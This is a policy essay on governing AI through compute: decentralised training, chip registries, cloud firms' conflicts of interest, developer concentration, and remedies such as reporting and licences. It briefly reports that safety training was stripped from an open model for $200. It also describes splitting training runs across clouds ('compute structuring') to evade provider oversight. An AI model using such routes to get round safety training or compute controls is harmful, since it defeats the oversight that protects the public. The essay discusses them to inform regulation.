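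Some dangerous abilities need little computing at any stage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. At the H100 rent of March 2026, that much computing would cost under $200,000. The paper also describes researchers who removed the safety training from a freely downloadable Meta model with one GPU and $200. It accepts that governments need other tools for cases like these.

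Barnett goes further and wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model, but a few GPUs can run it, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. On this view, concentrating training at a few large sites helps governments control AI only until someone trains a dangerous model and its weights get out.

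### Training across many sites

Until recently, all the chips in a large training run had to sit close together. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ways of spreading them out. In distributed training, one company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge.

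Distributed training causes regulators little trouble, because one known company still runs every site. Developers may also continue to prefer single large sites, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but forecast that developers would build single sites of several gigawatts first. The record for computing capacity in one data centre doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

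Decentralised training has to overcome slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that training a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 over home internet links would take 5,000 years if the machines exchanged results at every step. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results. The start-up Prime Intellect used it to train the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1. Its sites trained separately for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for seven minutes.

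Reinforcement learning can suit scattered machines even better, because each machine can attempt tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect collected such attempts from more than 800 machines to train a later model, INTELLECT-2.

At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing of xAI's Grok 4. They had been growing twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to do this within the decade. At the peak of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, its machines could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is far below the 2026 frontier but above the European Union's threshold.

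A more immediate danger is that a customer could split a training run among several clouds so that each provider sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Within one cloud, constant traffic between machines exposes a customer using shell companies, but that traffic is absent when the machines are in different clouds and communicate only every 38 minutes.

In the DiLoCo experiments, splitting a run across eight sites instead of one wasted about a third of the computing. That would raise the cost of a run of 10^26 operations from roughly $190 million to about $285 million, which a determined state might pay. Cloud providers could still detect the split run by comparing records of large tenants and their traffic, which would be much easier with five providers than with a hundred. Kryś and colleagues also point out that the customer still needs just as many chips,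 so export controls on chips keep much of their value.

### Chips that drop out of sight

A regulator can learn how many chips exist by counting them at the factory. But resale makes the chips harder to find, and rental through intermediaries hides who is using them even when the regulator knows where they are.

If regulators lost track of 1 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, 200,000 would be missing, enough for a training run of 10^27 operations if someone collected them in one place. Barnett argues more generally that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if large, visible data centres hold nearly all the rest.

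Sastry and colleagues suggest a register in which each chip has a unique ID and sellers report every transfer. It would work best with few chip factories, since a smuggler could not easily build a new factory to make unregistered chips. Barnett also wants new chips to run only after their location is verified. This would detect a chip moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but not someone in Shenzhen renting a chip that stayed in Johor, so customer checks would still be needed.

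Barnett also proposes that governments limit chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large clouds instead. Small developers could still use chips, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. But Nvidia has spent years helping neoclouds buy chips to reduce its dependence on the hyperscalers, and this policy would push the market back towards the hyperscalers. A start-up turned away by one large cloud would have fewer others to try.

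### More owners, but few factories

More firms now own or rent out chips, as brokers and state buyers join cloud providers. Nvidia's records also cover a shrinking share of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

TSMC makes most of the chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. To print the finest circuits, it relies on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which models its proposals on nuclear governance, compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the nuclear-related goods controlled by an international suppliers' group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip are done by only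 one to three companies.

A regulator can therefore still learn about nearly all new chips from a handful of firms, even if hundreds own them later. The main exception is Huawei, which makes chips outside this network. State buyers pose a different problem. Officials in Abu Dhabi can inspect G42's data centres, but the company's chairman is the national security adviser, so the state would be checking itself. Barnett also expects governments to resist letting foreign inspectors into military data centres. Other countries could use a good register to learn how many chips had entered such a site, but not what ran on them.

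### The firms that would do the policing

Even if all the premises hold and a regulator asks the few large chip owners to watch the developers, many of those owners would have a financial interest in the outcome. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic, Nvidia has guaranteed leases for OpenAI, and SpaceX both rents computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it.

Regardless of how dangerous a training run is, SpaceX has reasons to judge Anthropic both too kindly and too harshly. If it cut Anthropic off over an unsafe run, it would lose a large part of its AI revenue, so it has a reason to overlook problems. But cutting Anthropic off would also slow down a competitor to Grok, so SpaceX has a reason to exaggerate them.

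Sastry and colleagues say that cloud companies have "flawed incentives" and suggest that a regulator set the conditions for access, leaving the companies only to carry them out. The regulator would still rely on cloud companies for information, but it could compare one firm's records with another's. If TSMC and Nvidia reported delivering 100,000 chips to a cloud company that declared only 80,000, the firms would have to explain the difference. This comparison is practical because there are few suppliers. It would not expose a cloud company that declared every chip but lied about what a customer was doing with them.

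The same firms can also influence the rules. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and to gain political power as they grow. Officials have some protection because the firms' interests sometimes conflict. Nvidia, for example, fought the GAIN AI Act, while Amazon and Microsoft supported it. The greater danger is a rule that suits all the established firms because it burdens newcomers more. If a licence cost $5 million, it would add less than 0.05 per cent to the cost of an $11 billion-a-year research programme, but 2.6 per cent to the cost of a newcomer's single $190 million training run.

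### Fewer developers, for and against

Some people value concentration because it limits how many developers have to agree. Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. Barnett warns that if more countries develop advanced AI, negotiators will have more parties to satisfy.

An agreement should be easier to keep when fewer developers are involved. Five developers form 10 pairs that must trust each other, while twelve form 66. If each developer had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise, all five would keep it 77 per cent of the time, but all twelve would do so only 54 per cent of the time.

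But having few developers does not remove the reason to race. Only three have recently set records for capability, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are still multiplying their spending on computing every year. A developer may also gain more by breaking a promise when it has two serious competitors than when it has eleven.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", a period when large organisations are well ahead of everyone else and trusted developers can learn to make powerful models safe before such models become common. A small group can also use this period to gather power, and outsiders cannot be sure that the leading developers are trustworthy.

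Critics of concentration worry most about a company's power to set conditions that other people cannot negotiate. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls it private governance when a company does this through its contracts and technical choices. He sees the greatest risk to people's rights where a service is important, hard to replace and opaque, and where nobody can effectively review the company's decisions. Nvidia's allocations fitted that description well in the spring of 2026, but less well by December, when small renters could find chips elsewhere.

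Marciniak also warns that universities without industrial amounts of computing cannot reproduce or challenge developers' claims about their models. He is right about reproducing them, since even Britain's Isambard-AI is too small for a frontier training run. But testing a finished model takes much less computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes under 1 per cent of the original training compute. Isambard-AI could do 1 per cent of a 10^26-operation training run in about six days. To check whether someone could easily remove a frontier model's safety training by fine-tuning it, researchers would mainly need the developer to give them the model.

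Because there are so few chipmakers, regulators can get most of the visibility they want without keeping the number of developers low. The case for limiting developers therefore depends on whether a smaller group might reach agreement more easily, which is uncertain while the leaders keep racing. The concentration of power is clearer than this benefit, because a few companies already decide who can train the largest models.

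### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What a regulator would gain | Who would get chips | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by chipmakers and clouds | A record of large purchases, rentals and runs | No direct change | Valuable secrets in one place |
| Fair-access duties | Evidence of how sellers choose | More newcomers, if enforcement works | Disputes over what is fair |
| Public computing | Its own means of testing models | Researchers and approved companies | Public money, at well below frontier scale |
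| Licences for large runs | Power to refuse a run in advance | Developers that pass the tests | Delay, and an advantage for established firms |
| Caps and one central project | Direct control of the largest runs | The project, with smaller runs for others | Great power in one institution |

Reporting is the best place to start because it uses existing concentration without adding to it. A government would still need to protect the reports, which would attract spies. Belfield describes one way to limit how much the reports reveal. An auditor sends a coded question to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

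A fair-access duty could require Nvidia or a large cloud provider to publish how it ranks buyers, explain refusals and accept outside review. This could conflict with a duty to refuse dangerous customers, unless the law listed the permitted grounds for refusal. A fair-access duty would help start-ups but give officials little information about what those companies did with the chips.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues for shared resources that users help run. Officials decide who gets time on an ordinary public supercomputer, but here users would help set the rules, monitor one another's use and settle disputes, as some irrigation districts and fisheries have done for centuries. The international collaboration BigScience has already trained an openly licensed language model with a public grant of supercomputer time. But Garrido-Merchán lists the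 shortage of computing power as one of the main limits on the idea, and a few thousand GPUs are too few for a frontier cluster, however they are shared.

Belfield's licensing plan starts with a risk assessment before a large training run and could lead to formal approval, as for a rocket launch. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for such a run. He would also allow only countries with an approved system of regulation to import the chips. This would make chip allocation a tool of safety policy, but whoever ran the scheme could also use it to punish a country for unrelated reasons. Case-by-case export licences already carry that danger.

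Governments could also limit the supply of computing power. An annual quota on chip production would slow everyone, but Sastry and colleagues warn that it would raise prices and hurt those who already struggle to afford chips. They also describe a public reserve that would buy most or all leading chips and release them at a chosen pace. Buying Nvidia's output alone would cost roughly $400 billion a year, based on analysts' August 2026 sales forecasts, though the reserve could recover much of that by selling or renting out the chips.

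The most concentrated proposal is to cap the size of everyone's training runs except those of one central project. Belfield favours a project led by the United States with its allies and companies. It could have strong security and would end the race among its members, but not with countries left outside. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting such a project by having its chips start a large run only after several parties approve it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Nobody has shown that this would work on a large cluster, and each party could veto useful research as well as dangerous research.

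By 2026 some proposals relied less on computing as a measure of danger. Barnett wants developers to report their models' abilities, their incidents and their hardware stocks to governments. That would catch an efficient model that used few chips, which a computing threshold would miss. But Barnett concedes that existing tests often fail to measure important abilities, and that nobody knows what level should trigger a halt. Belfield had explained that governments started with computing because they can know the size of a planned run in advance, but often learn what the model can do only after training. A regulator can therefore use the size of a run to decide which developers to visit before training begins, and tests of the model to judge whether they should release it.
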